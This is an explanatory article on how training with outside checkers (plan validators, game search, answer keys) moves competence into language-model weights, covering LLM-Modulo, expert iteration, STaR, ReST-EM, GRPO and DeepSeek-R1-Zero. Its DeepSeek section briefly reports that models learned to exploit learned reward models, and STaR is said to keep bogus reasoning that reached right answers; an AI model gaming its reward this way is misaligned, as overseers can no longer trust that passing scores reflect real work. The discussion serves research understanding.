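# Training external verifiers into model weights: whether outside checking becomes inside competence

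## What does it mean to train a verifier into a model?

Many artificial intelligence systems pair a neural network that proposes answers with a separate program that checks them. In chess the program applies the rules, in software it runs a test suite, and in mathematics it is a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. The program can run whenever someone uses the system and discard bad answers. Developers can also use its verdicts during training so that the network produces fewer bad answers to begin with. Internalisation is the process by which training lets a network do alone what it previously did only with an outside component. Researchers dispute how far this process goes and what remains outside the network.

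### Four blocks and a validator

Blocksworld is a standard test problem in automated planning, with blocks on a table and a hand that can hold one block at a time. The hand can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes an example with four blocks. A blue block is on top of an orange one, a red and a yellow block are on the table, and the goal is to put the orange block on the blue one. The four-step solution is to unstack blue from orange, put blue down, pick up orange, and stack orange on blue.

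A language model that reads this problem and writes a plan is a generator. Nothing in the way it produces text prevents it from starting with "pick up the orange block", which is impossible while the blue one lies on top. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposal, and its job here is to catch that mistake. The usual verifier for planning is VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox published in 2004. VAL reads the plan and a formal description of the domain in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The description lists each action's preconditions (what must hold before it) and effects (what it makes true or false).

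Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, give the exact definition of a valid plan. A state *S* is the set of facts that hold at a given moment. If *S* satisfies the preconditions of an action *a*, the next state is

succ(*S*, *a*) = (*S* minus the facts that *a* makes false) plus the facts that *a* makes true.

A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ is valid if, starting from the initial state *s*₁ and setting *s*ᵢ₊₁ = succ(*s*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ), every *s*ᵢ satisfies the preconditions of *a*ᵢ and the last state, *s*ₙ₊₁, satisfies the goal. A plan can fail by breaking a precondition, as it would if it started by lifting the orange block, or by not reaching the goal. If it stops after the third step, for example, every action can be carried out, but the orange block is still in the hand.

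To apply the definition, VAL has to compute the plan's intermediate states, and *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes it as simulating the plan symbolically. VAL therefore contains a simulator, a program that computes the state that results from an action. The verifier also compares states with the preconditions and the goal, which a simulator alone does not do.

A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong proposal and complete if it never rejects a right one. VAL is an exact verifier because it applies the formal rules of the task, but it is sound only if the PDDL description of those rules is correct. If the description leaves out the rule that the hand can hold only one block, VAL will accept plans that lift two at once. A learned verifier is a trained network, and it can both accept wrong proposals and reject right ones. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification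 Limitations of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to judge Blocksworld plans. It accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans and rejected 24 of 155 right ones. On a version of the same problems with misleading names for the blocks and actions, it was nearly sound but of little use as a verifier, accepting only 2 of 397 wrong plans but rejecting 100 of 103 right ones.

A language model and VAL form a hybrid system when they work together to produce an answer. A single model is one trained network that answers with no outside component. The label depends on what runs when someone asks for an answer, not on what was used in training or scoring. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave language models 360 new planning tasks with all tools switched off. They used the verifier VAL only to check the finished answers, so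 the language models' scores are single-model results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner, a program that searches for plans.

### The model proposes, the checkers decide

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University (2024) argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans on their own, but can propose plans worth checking. They set out a general design for hybrid systems, called LLM-Modulo. The language model writes a candidate plan, reformulator modules translate it into the format each checker needs, and the checkers, called critics, examine it. Hard critics test correctness and can be VAL for a PDDL problem, unit tests for code, or a simulator. Soft critics assess qualities such as style and fit with the user's preferences, and may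 themselves be language models. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt and the model writes another plan.

People help write the domain description once per domain and help clarify the goal once per problem. The design excludes them from the loop, partly to save their time and partly because a person who keeps re-prompting a model can unknowingly steer it to the answer.

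Soundness and completeness have slightly different meanings when applied to a whole planning system. A sound planner returns only valid plans, and a complete one finds a plan whenever one exists. LLM-Modulo gets its soundness from the hard critics, which must accept a plan before the system returns it. Its completeness depends on the generator, because VAL cannot accept a plan that the language model never writes. Kambhampati and colleagues report that, with VAL as critic, accuracy on Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. On the version with misleading names, it reached only about 10% because the model seldom proposed a plausible candidate.

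The critics in this loop both select answers and explain what was wrong with them. Stechly and colleagues separated these two roles on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 of them with a single answer. It solved 68 when the researchers asked it the same question up to 15 times and VAL picked out a correct plan if one turned up. Feedback that named the first error raised the total to 87, while telling it only that the plan was wrong raised it to 60. Explanations helped here, but more than half of the improvement from 40 to 87 came from selection alone, with no information passing back to the model.

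### From filter to training signal

Selection can also happen during training, before anyone uses the model. Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* that planning pipelines mostly use VAL as a filter, a repair aid or a data-cleaning tool, and rarely as a source of training signal. In their own experiment, a small language model (1.7 billion parameters) wrote several candidate plans for each problem, and VAL's findings set the reward: +1 for a valid plan that reached the goal, +0.1 for a well-formed plan that missed it, −0.1 for a violated precondition, and 0 for syntax errors and other failures. The training algorithm then adjusted the model's weights to make the higher-scoring plans more probable. This is an example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program computes the reward by checking the answer.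 After training, the model keeps the adjusted weights and can run without VAL.

*(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) proposes that training a reasoning model partially compiles the verifier's signal into the generator. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by RLVR, to write a long intermediate text before they answer, and they had made large gains on planning problems that defeated earlier models. Compiling a program translates it ahead of time, so the machine need not interpret it afresh on each run. Similarly, the verifier does its work once, during training, instead of at every use. The paper relates this to a saying attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, that intelligence is "shifting the test part of generate-test into the generate ...". It also calls the procedure "train time LLM-Modulo", in which the loop is the same but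 a rejection changes the weights instead of the next prompt.

Training with a verifier works only if the model can already produce a correct answer within a practical number of guesses. Otherwise, the verifier has nothing to select. When Belcamino and colleagues started from the base model, the rewards were extremely sparse, so they first trained it for one pass on example plans. Training also has to proceed in stages, because a model trained on problems of one size soon guesses badly as problems get larger. Each stage enables the model to guess correct answers to somewhat harder problems, which gives the verifier something to select in the next stage.

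This is thin evidence. Kambhampati and colleagues interpret results that others obtained by several methods, and they don't measure how much of a verifier has moved into the model, so "partially" could mean almost any amount. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati argued that fine-tuning a model on planning merely turns the task into approximate retrieval from memory and does not prove that the model can plan. The 2025 paper retains this idea in its description of compiling reasoning into retrieval. A more generous reading would be that the network learns the rules themselves. The reward in the Belcamino experiment can't show which reading is right, because each plan receives one of four numbers, none of which identifies the precondition that failed, and any internal change that produces more acceptable plans will raise the score.

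### What the network may have taken over

The weakest result of training a verifier into a model is a tendency to propose outputs the verifier accepts. Researchers can measure this by counting how many of the model's first attempts pass before and after training, using the verifier only to score them. A high count could reflect a grasp of the rules, but it could also reflect many memorized patterns.

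Learning to check plans is different from learning to write them, because a checking procedure has to work even on plans the model would never write. The test is to give the model valid and faulty plans from other sources and ask whether each is valid. Valmeekam and colleagues also require it to name the first impossible action and an unmet precondition. A harder test uses plans longer than any in the training data, where remembering what short valid plans look like is of little help.

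Sarrof and colleagues studied when transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can learn such a procedure. Under an idealised model of training, they proved that transformers can learn from short plans to verify long ones in domains where every listed effect of an action changes something. In Blocksworld, which is such a domain, the network only has to count. The fact "the orange block is clear" is false at the start of the example. Unstacking the blue block makes it true, picking up the orange block makes it false, and stacking the orange block makes it true again. To check the fact at any point, the network can take the number of times actions have made it true, subtract the number of times they have made it false, and add one if it was true initially. The result is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. This count goes wrong if actions can also switch on a fact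 that is already true. The network must then find the last action that affected the fact, and transformers tend not to do this reliably on plans longer than those they trained on.

The experiments agreed with the theory. In the countable domains, small transformers trained on plans of up to 100 actions also judged plans of up to 200 accurately. On a puzzle about switching off lights, where the effects of actions depended on the current state, they did no better than chance, but they generalised perfectly once the researchers rewrote the puzzle in countable form. The transformers were trained directly on plans labelled correct or incorrect, so the experiments don't show whether a generator would learn the same procedure from verdicts on its own proposals.

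The last candidate is a model of what actions lead to, the counterpart of the simulator inside VAL. Researchers can test for it by giving the network a state and a series of actions and asking for the resulting state. They can also look inside the network with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact off its internal activity. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) used such probes in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, after training a nine-billion-parameter language model on example plans. Models trained on plans without intermediate states solved about 99% of new problems of the familiar size. Yet the versions trained on efficient plans from a conventional planner rated every legal next action above every illegal one in only 9% of Blocksworld cases, even though probes on the same networks distinguished legal from illegal actions almost perfectly.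 In versions trained on random legal moves, probes could detect whether the hand was empty but did poorly at identifying which block lay on which.

The training data plausibly explains the 9%. Efficient plans never contain legal but pointless moves, so training on them does not teach the network to rate such a move above an impossible one. Versions trained on random legal moves got the ranking right in 80% of cases. Emami and colleagues trained on example plans, without a verifier's rewards, and did not test whether the network uses the information that the probes found. Even so, the network produced near-perfect plans with an incomplete representation of the blocks, so good proposals are weak evidence that a network has absorbed the rest of the verifier.

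### Checking in writing

The chain of thought, the text that a model writes before its final answer, falls between the weights and an outside tool. A model with the four-block problem could write down which blocks are clear after each step, and so discover that the orange one is not. This uses no outside program, so it is still a single model. But the weights hold only the disposition to check, and the model has to do the check in the text, which takes time, on each new problem.

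Schultz, Adamek and colleagues built this middle case for board games in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024). External search needs a controller program outside the model. For internal search, they trained the model on search trees written out as text. The model could then expand positions, evaluate them and carry the values back to the starting position in a single call.

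Reasoning models can be expensive to run. In a price comparison by Kambhampati and colleagues, 100 planning problems cost $42.12 with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Price is only a rough guide to computation, since DeepSeek's R1, also a reasoning model, cost $2.07. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) on a task, while conventional planners typically finish within seconds on one processor core. Text that looks like a check also isn't always one. According to the 2025 paper by Kambhampati and colleagues, models trained on the written-out steps of a search algorithm often produced steps that the algorithm would rule out, and sometimes still reached the right answer.

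Some people who doubt that language-model agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions, will be dangerous rely on the difference between hybrid systems and single models. They accept that hybrids plan well, but credit the outside components, which people have to build for each kind of task. If training can move the work of those components into the weights, or into text the model writes for itself, the difference is less reassuring.

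## How does expert iteration turn search results into network weights?

Expert iteration is a training loop in which a search improves on a network's choices and the network then learns to imitate the improved choices. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it with the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons. Black wins by linking the top edge to the bottom, and White wins by linking the left edge to the right. A search program outside the network contains these rules, and the loop trains the results of its searches into the network's weights.

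### One turn of the loop

The network is a policy network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move without looking ahead. Anthony and colleagues call it the apprentice. The expert is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates thousands of games from a position and concentrates on the moves that do well.

In each turn of the loop, the apprentice plays games against itself to produce varied positions. The expert searches each position and returns improved move probabilities. A new apprentice trains on these pairs of positions and probabilities. The new apprentice then guides the expert's search in the next turn, which makes the expert stronger.

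For each move *a* in a position *s*, the search records *n*(*s*, *a*), the number of simulations that tried the move, and *r*(*s*, *a*), the sum of their results. At each step of a simulated game it picks the move with the highest value of

*r*(*s*, *a*)/*n*(*s*, *a*) + *c* √(ln *n*(*s*) / *n*(*s*, *a*)) + *w* π(*a*|*s*) / (*n*(*s*, *a*) + 1),

where *n*(*s*) is the number of visits to the position, π(*a*|*s*) is the network's probability for the move, and *c* and *w* are constants. The first term is the move's average result so far. The second favours moves that the search has seldom tried, and the third favours moves that the network considers likely. When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the basic version of the search finishes the game with random moves and credits the result to every move on the path.

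The third term shrinks as visits accumulate, so the network mainly influences which moves the search explores first. In Hex, search with a trained network won 97% of games against the same search without one, even though using the network halved the search's speed. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search raised its win rate to only 56%.

When the simulations are finished, the training target for each move is its share of the visits, *n*(*s*, *a*)/*n*(*s*). Visits are a steadier guide than average results, because a move tried twice can have a perfect average by luck. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the cross-entropy between the target and the network's output:

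*L* = −Σₐ [*n*(*s*, *a*)/*n*(*s*)] ln π(*a*|*s*).

### A position with three moves

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search runs 100 simulations. The network's probabilities steer it towards the first move, but simulated games that begin with the second go better, so the search visits the moves 20, 70 and 10 times. The training target is therefore (0.2, 0.7, 0.1).

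Before training, the loss is −(0.2 ln 0.5 + 0.7 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2), or about 1.14 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Training can reduce it by at most about 0.34 nats, to a minimum of about 0.80 when the network's output exactly matches the target. The minimum is above zero because the target spreads its probability over three moves.

Networks of this kind compute a score for each move and convert the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to each score is the network's probability for that move minus the target. Here the slopes are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1, so a training step lowers the first move's score, raises the second's, and slightly lowers the third's.

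A simpler target, (0, 1, 0), would record only the move the search chose. Training would then push the first and third moves towards zero, although the search visited one of them twice as often as the other. Anthony and colleagues compared the two targets on 100,000 positions. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, but the one trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to winning about 57% of games. With visit shares, the network is penalized only slightly for confusing two moves of similar strength, so it can concentrate its accuracy on decisions that matter. Visit shares also include information about moves that the current search rejects but a later search may need to examine.

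### What the weights keep

The training target contains only the search's conclusion. The tree of simulated games, including the replies that made the first move look bad, does not enter the loss. Anthony and colleagues mention that a vector of well under a kilobyte can summarise each plan, which took 10,000 simulations to produce in their experiments. The network has to reproduce that vector from the position alone, in one pass. As with VAL's rewards for plans, the loss does not depend on how the network does this.

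However, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) point out in *Policy Gradient Search* that a network can generalise, while a search finds strong moves for one position but learns nothing that applies to others. After training on the results of many searches, the network can estimate the result of a search in a position it hasn't seen. The next search starts from that estimate and gets further with the same number of simulations.

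In Hex, expert iteration trained stronger networks than REINFORCE, and did so faster. REINFORCE is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts move probabilities from game results without any search. Later apprentices comfortably outperformed experts from earlier in training, so their weights had absorbed enough to make up for playing without the lookahead those experts used.

The finished system also beat MoHex 1.0 on a 9×9 board. Versions of MoHex had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009, using a hand-built theorem prover to rule out inferior moves. The new system had learned from only the rules. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 75.3% of games against MoHex with the same number, and 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000. It still won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move, more than six times as long as the new system's search took. MoHex 2.0 was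 considerably stronger and not available for the comparison, though a system that Anthony and colleagues trained for the 2019 paper beat it. All these wins came from networks combined with search, because the search was running during the matches.

The quality of the search affects what the network learns. In the 2019 paper, Anthony and colleagues ran expert iteration with three search methods of different strength, then had the trained networks play each other without search. The networks ranked in the same order as the searches that had trained them, and the differences between them had built up over many rounds. In any one round, the strength of the search limits how much a new apprentice can learn by imitating it. If searching no longer changes the network's probabilities, the network can't learn anything more by imitation.

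### Adding the result of the game

Visit counts are only as good as the search's evaluations of the positions it reaches, and finishing each game with random moves gives crude evaluations. A value network, which outputs the expected result from a position, can do better, and the obvious target to train it on is who won the game. Anthony and colleagues took the results from games between apprentices, because playing enough games in which the expert chose every move would have taken too much computation.

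DeepMind, which had developed expert iteration independently for Go, had roughly 100,000 times as much computation for training and could use the expert's own games. AlphaGo Zero, the program that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), has a single network with two outputs: the move probabilities **p** and the value *v*. It plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations to choose each move. At the end of a game the program applies the scoring rules and labels every position with *z*, which is +1 if the player to move there went on to win and −1 if that player lost. The loss for a position is

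*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σₐ πₐ ln *p*ₐ + *c*‖θ‖².

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. The second is the same cross-entropy as in Hex, but πₐ is now the search's probability for move *a*. The third penalises large weights θ to limit overfitting. When a simulation in AlphaGo Zero's search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it without random playouts. The search averages these evaluations for each move, and its selection rule adds to that average a bonus of *c*′ *P*(*s*, *a*) √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)), where *P* is the network's probability, *N* counts visits and *c*′ is a constant.

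The two targets carry different amounts of outside information. The value target *z* comes from an exact verifier, since the rules of Go determine who won. The move target π comes partly from the rules and partly from the network. A simulator applies the rules to determine which position follows each move, but the network's own *v* evaluates most of those positions. If *v* overrates some kind of position, the search can favor moves that lead there, and the network will learn to play them. Games that end in defeat then correct *v*, which in turn corrects later searches.

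As a further safeguard, AlphaGo Zero let a new network generate training games only if it won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped this test for AlphaZero and updated one network continually. They trained a separate copy for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and set *z* to 0 for a draw. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. Both DeepMind programs kept the rules outside the network and used search during matches, so their victories do not measure what the network alone had learned.

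### Sampling instead of searching

For language models, a substitute for tree search that takes less computation is to sample answers from the model, keep those that pass a check, and train on them. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *STaR* with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, and named expert iteration as an inspiration. The model writes a chain of reasoning and an answer for each question in a training set. The program keeps the text if the answer matches the answer key, fine-tunes the original model on everything it has kept, and uses the improved model for the next round.

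The model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong, so the loop eventually stalls. Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to those questions as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy was 36.6% with only examples of reasoning in the prompt, 68.8% after the basic loop, and 72.5% with hints. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.7%.

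An answer key is a weaker check than the rules of a game. With five options, a random guess is right a fifth of the time, and the program then keeps whatever reasoning came before it. Zelikman and colleagues found such cases, including arguments that only asserted that the chosen answer had the required property. Drawing more varied samples made the problem worse in their experiments, because more bad reasoning led to right answers.

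In *Beyond Human Data* (2023), Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues trained models from Google's PaLM 2 family with ReST-EM, a method that relies on varied samples. They drew 32 solutions to each competition mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. They checked the mathematics against known answers and the programs against test cases, kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, and fine-tuned the base model on them. One mathematics run reached 41.9% after three rounds, while a single round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, so repeating the loop helped slightly more than collecting the extra samples in one round. On programming, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second made the model worse, probably because it overfitted the small set of training problems.

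Singh and colleagues also set out the mathematics that connects filtering to expert iteration. If *p*(*y*|*x*) is the model's probability of writing solution *y* to problem *x*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, the ideal training target is

*q*(*y*|*x*) ∝ *r*(*x*, *y*) *p*(*y*|*x*).

Suppose a model writes one of three solutions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the checker rejects only the first. The target becomes (0, 0.6, 0.4). The filter has removed the wrong solution and scaled up the others in proportion, so the second is still one and a half times as likely as the third. This means the filter can't favor the better of two correct solutions. In the Hex example, by contrast, the search changed the balance between all three moves because it evaluated where each one led.

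Both experiments used models that are weak by current standards, but later work has built on the method. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposed extending STaR's sampling and verification from single chains of reasoning to strategies for reasoning. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) returned to tree search in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained game-playing programs by expert iteration and recorded the programs' searches, which used 50 simulations per position. A separate program replayed each record under the exact rules of the game and discarded any it could not reproduce. It then turned the rest into text that names the chosen move, describes where it leads, and compares it with at most one alternative.

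This text preserves some of the reasons that a visit-count target discards, but not the whole search tree. After a four-billion-parameter model was trained on it, the model's win rate on games held out of training rose from 15% to 45%, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6. The model receives no search results when it answers. The size of the improvement varied between base models.

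### Two readings of the loop

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), saw AlphaGo Zero as a template for safe training. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017), he described the network as learning to bypass a computationally intensive search, which itself keeps improving because the network does. His proposal, now known as iterated distillation and amplification, keeps this structure but replaces the search with amplification, which uses a model many times to reach a better decision than it would make in one go. For example, a person might split a question into parts and hand them to copies of the model. Distillation then trains a new model to give the better decision directly, and the cycle repeats.

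Christiano hoped this could avoid the need for a reward function that captures everything people care about, which nobody knows how to write. If the first model is aligned and each amplification preserves alignment, the loop could produce a very capable model that is still aligned. He did not think tree search would preserve alignment, since it would maximise a simple goal in the real world. A commenter on the post noted that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's probabilities tied to reality, while splitting questions into parts provides no comparable outcome to check against. Another commenter doubted the distillation step because ordinary supervised training does not guarantee that the new model is safe.

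The writer Gwern Branwen applied the same pattern to commercial reasoning models in January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to its model o1. Gwern argued that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for the next one. When o1 reaches the right answer to a hard problem after a long attempt, the developer can cut the dead ends from its text and train the successor on the clean version. The long attempt serves as the search, and the successor learns its conclusion. On this view, a company might keep its most expensive model private and sell a cheaper one trained on its output.

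Gwern was inferring OpenAI's methods from outside the company, and admitted he was guessing at what its staff believed. A reader asked where the feedback would come from for tasks other than games, simple programs and formal proofs, since no exact verifier can settle whether a book summary is good. Without such a check, the successor model might learn from long attempts that ended in a worse answer than the earlier model's first guess.

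## How do verifiable rewards change a language model?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its failures as well as its successes. STaR and ReST-EM train only on answers that pass a check, whereas RLVR scores every answer and updates the model to make better answers more likely and worse ones less likely. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model. Developers were already using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a network trained on people's preferences scores each answer. *Tulu 3* kept the objective but replaced that network with a function that returns a fixed positive reward if the answer is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

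In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) distinguishes three kinds of automated check: comparing the final answer with a known solution, running the model's code against tests, and confirming that the output obeys a constraint such as a required format. None is as thorough as VAL's check of a plan.

### One training step

Suppose the prompt is a math contest problem whose answer is a number. The current model writes a group of solutions, choosing words partly at random so that the solutions differ. A program checks the final number in each solution and gives the solution a reward of 1 if the number is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training algorithm uses these rewards to adjust the model's weights, and the next step begins with new prompts and the adjusted model.

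The best-known algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in their 2024 paper on the model DeepSeekMath. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the model should be expected to do. GRPO drops the critic, as *Tricks or Traps?* (2025) explains, and compares each answer with the others in its group. The advantage of answer *i*, which determines how strongly the update favours it, is

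*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

If a share *p* of the answers in a group is right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +√((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each wrong one −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In a group of eight, a single right answer gets +2.65 and a single wrong answer gets −2.65. Mroueh points out that GRPO therefore gives the most weight to rare successes when a problem is hard for the model and to rare failures when it is easy.

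If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the rewards from that group have no effect on the weights. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which is also zero here, to avoid dividing by zero.) A model that solves a problem one time in ten will get all eight answers wrong 43% of the time, and one that solves it one time in a hundred will do so 92% of the time. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) substitutes the advantages into the formula for the update and shows that the update's average size contains the factor √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is largest when the model gets half its answers right.

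The algorithm divides each answer's probability under the new weights by its probability under the old ones, multiplies this ratio by the advantage, and changes the weights to increase the total. It also limits how much each answer can add to the total. With a limit of 0.2, an answer adds nothing further once its probability has risen by 20% if it was right, or fallen by 20% if it was wrong. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from.

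### Credit without an explanation

The verifier's verdict shows whether an answer passed, but not why. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Training therefore makes correct steps in a failed answer less likely, along with the mistake that made it fail, and makes mistakes in a passing answer more likely.

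Training works despite this because useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose that in the group of eight, both right answers and two of the wrong ones substitute the solution back into the original equation. The advantages of these four answers add up to 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 ≈ +2.3, so the update makes substituting back more likely, even though the reward doesn't check for it. A phrase that appears in one right answer and three wrong ones has a total advantage of zero. If it appears in one right answer and only two wrong ones, the total is +0.58, and the update makes the phrase more likely by chance. Over many groups, these chance effects tend to cancel out, while the increases for useful steps add up.

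Some verifiers return more than a pass or fail. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), the proof checker Lean scores the individual commands in a proof as well as the whole, with −0.1 for an erroneous command and −0.05 for a partially valid one. These scores locate errors for the training algorithm but don't provide corrections. A sound verifier can also become incomplete in practice. In this experiment, any proof that took more than 15 seconds to check counted as a failure, even if it was correct.

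### Reweighting the base model

The penalty makes it possible to calculate where training would end under ideal conditions. Take a single problem, and let π₀(*y*) be the base model's probability of writing answer *y* and π(*y*) the trained model's. The reward *r*(*y*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training maximises

Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *b* Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)).

The first sum is the success rate. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers that the base model seldom writes. The constant *b* sets the strength of the penalty.

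The probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and sets the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

*r*(*y*) − *b*(ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for π(*y*) gives

π(*y*) = π₀(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy thus multiplies the weight of every right answer by e^(1/*b*), leaves the weight of every wrong answer alone, and rescales. If the base model's success rate is *p*, the right answers now have a total weight of *p* e^(1/*b*) and the wrong ones 1 − *p*, so the new success rate is

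*p* e^(1/*b*) / (1 − *p* + *p* e^(1/*b*)).

With *b* = 0.25, the multiplier is e⁴, or about 54.6, so a success rate of 0.10 becomes 5.46/(0.90 + 5.46), or about 0.86. A success rate of 0.001 reaches only about 0.05, and a rate of zero stays at zero however small *b* is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise states that, under a KL penalty, the trained model can't give any probability to a particular answer if the base model gives it none. Standard language models give every possible text some probability, so an exact zero does not occur, but in practice an answer can be so improbable that it never appears in a sample.

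The formula preserves the relative probabilities of right answers, as filtering does. In the earlier filtering example, where only the first of three solutions was wrong, the probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.02, 0.59 and 0.39 at *b* = 0.25. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as *b* goes to zero, the policy approaches the base model filtered by the verifier, which here is (0, 0.6, 0.4). This limit makes precise the idea of compiling a verifier into a generator. Someone with the base model and the verifier could get the same distribution of answers by sampling until one passes, but that would take ten samples on average if *p* is 0.10, while the ideal trained model would need only one.

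*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this reweighting as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so the gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)) instead of 1, and it changes each round with the success rate *p*. Mroueh shows that, under mild assumptions, the success rate still settles above the base model's, provided that the base model sometimes succeeds.

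### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first public demonstration that RLVR could turn a base model into a strong reasoning model without any human-written examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained it from DeepSeek-V3 Base. The researchers prompted the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between markers. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers. The researchers checked mathematics answers against answer keys and programs against test cases. They avoided learned reward models at this stage because they had seen models learn to exploit them. They also skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because they suspected that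 human patterns of reasoning would narrow what the model tried.

Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. The researchers tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a number. The share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the researchers sampled several answers per problem and took the most common one. Both final scores were far above the average human contestant's.

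The chain of thought grew throughout training, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Both accuracy and length jumped when the maximum length was doubled to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Part of the improvement therefore depends on the written reasoning and would be lost if the model had to answer immediately. The model also began to question its own steps and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" increased suddenly. None of these changes was rewarded directly. They presumably spread because they were more common in correct answers, as substituting back was in the group of eight.

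R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on examples. The first round, which included a few thousand examples in a more conversational style, produced a model that scored only 59.0% on AIME. A further round of reinforcement learning on reasoning brought the next version to 74.0%, and the final model reached 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. The later stages mainly made the model better at following instructions and writing answers people liked.

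### Where training departs from the formula

R1-Zero's penalty had a strength of 0.001. At that setting the formula multiplies the odds of success by e¹⁰⁰⁰, which would turn even a one-in-a-billion success rate into near-certainty. Actual training falls far short of this because it can only reinforce right answers that the model produces, and 16 samples will almost never include one that rare.

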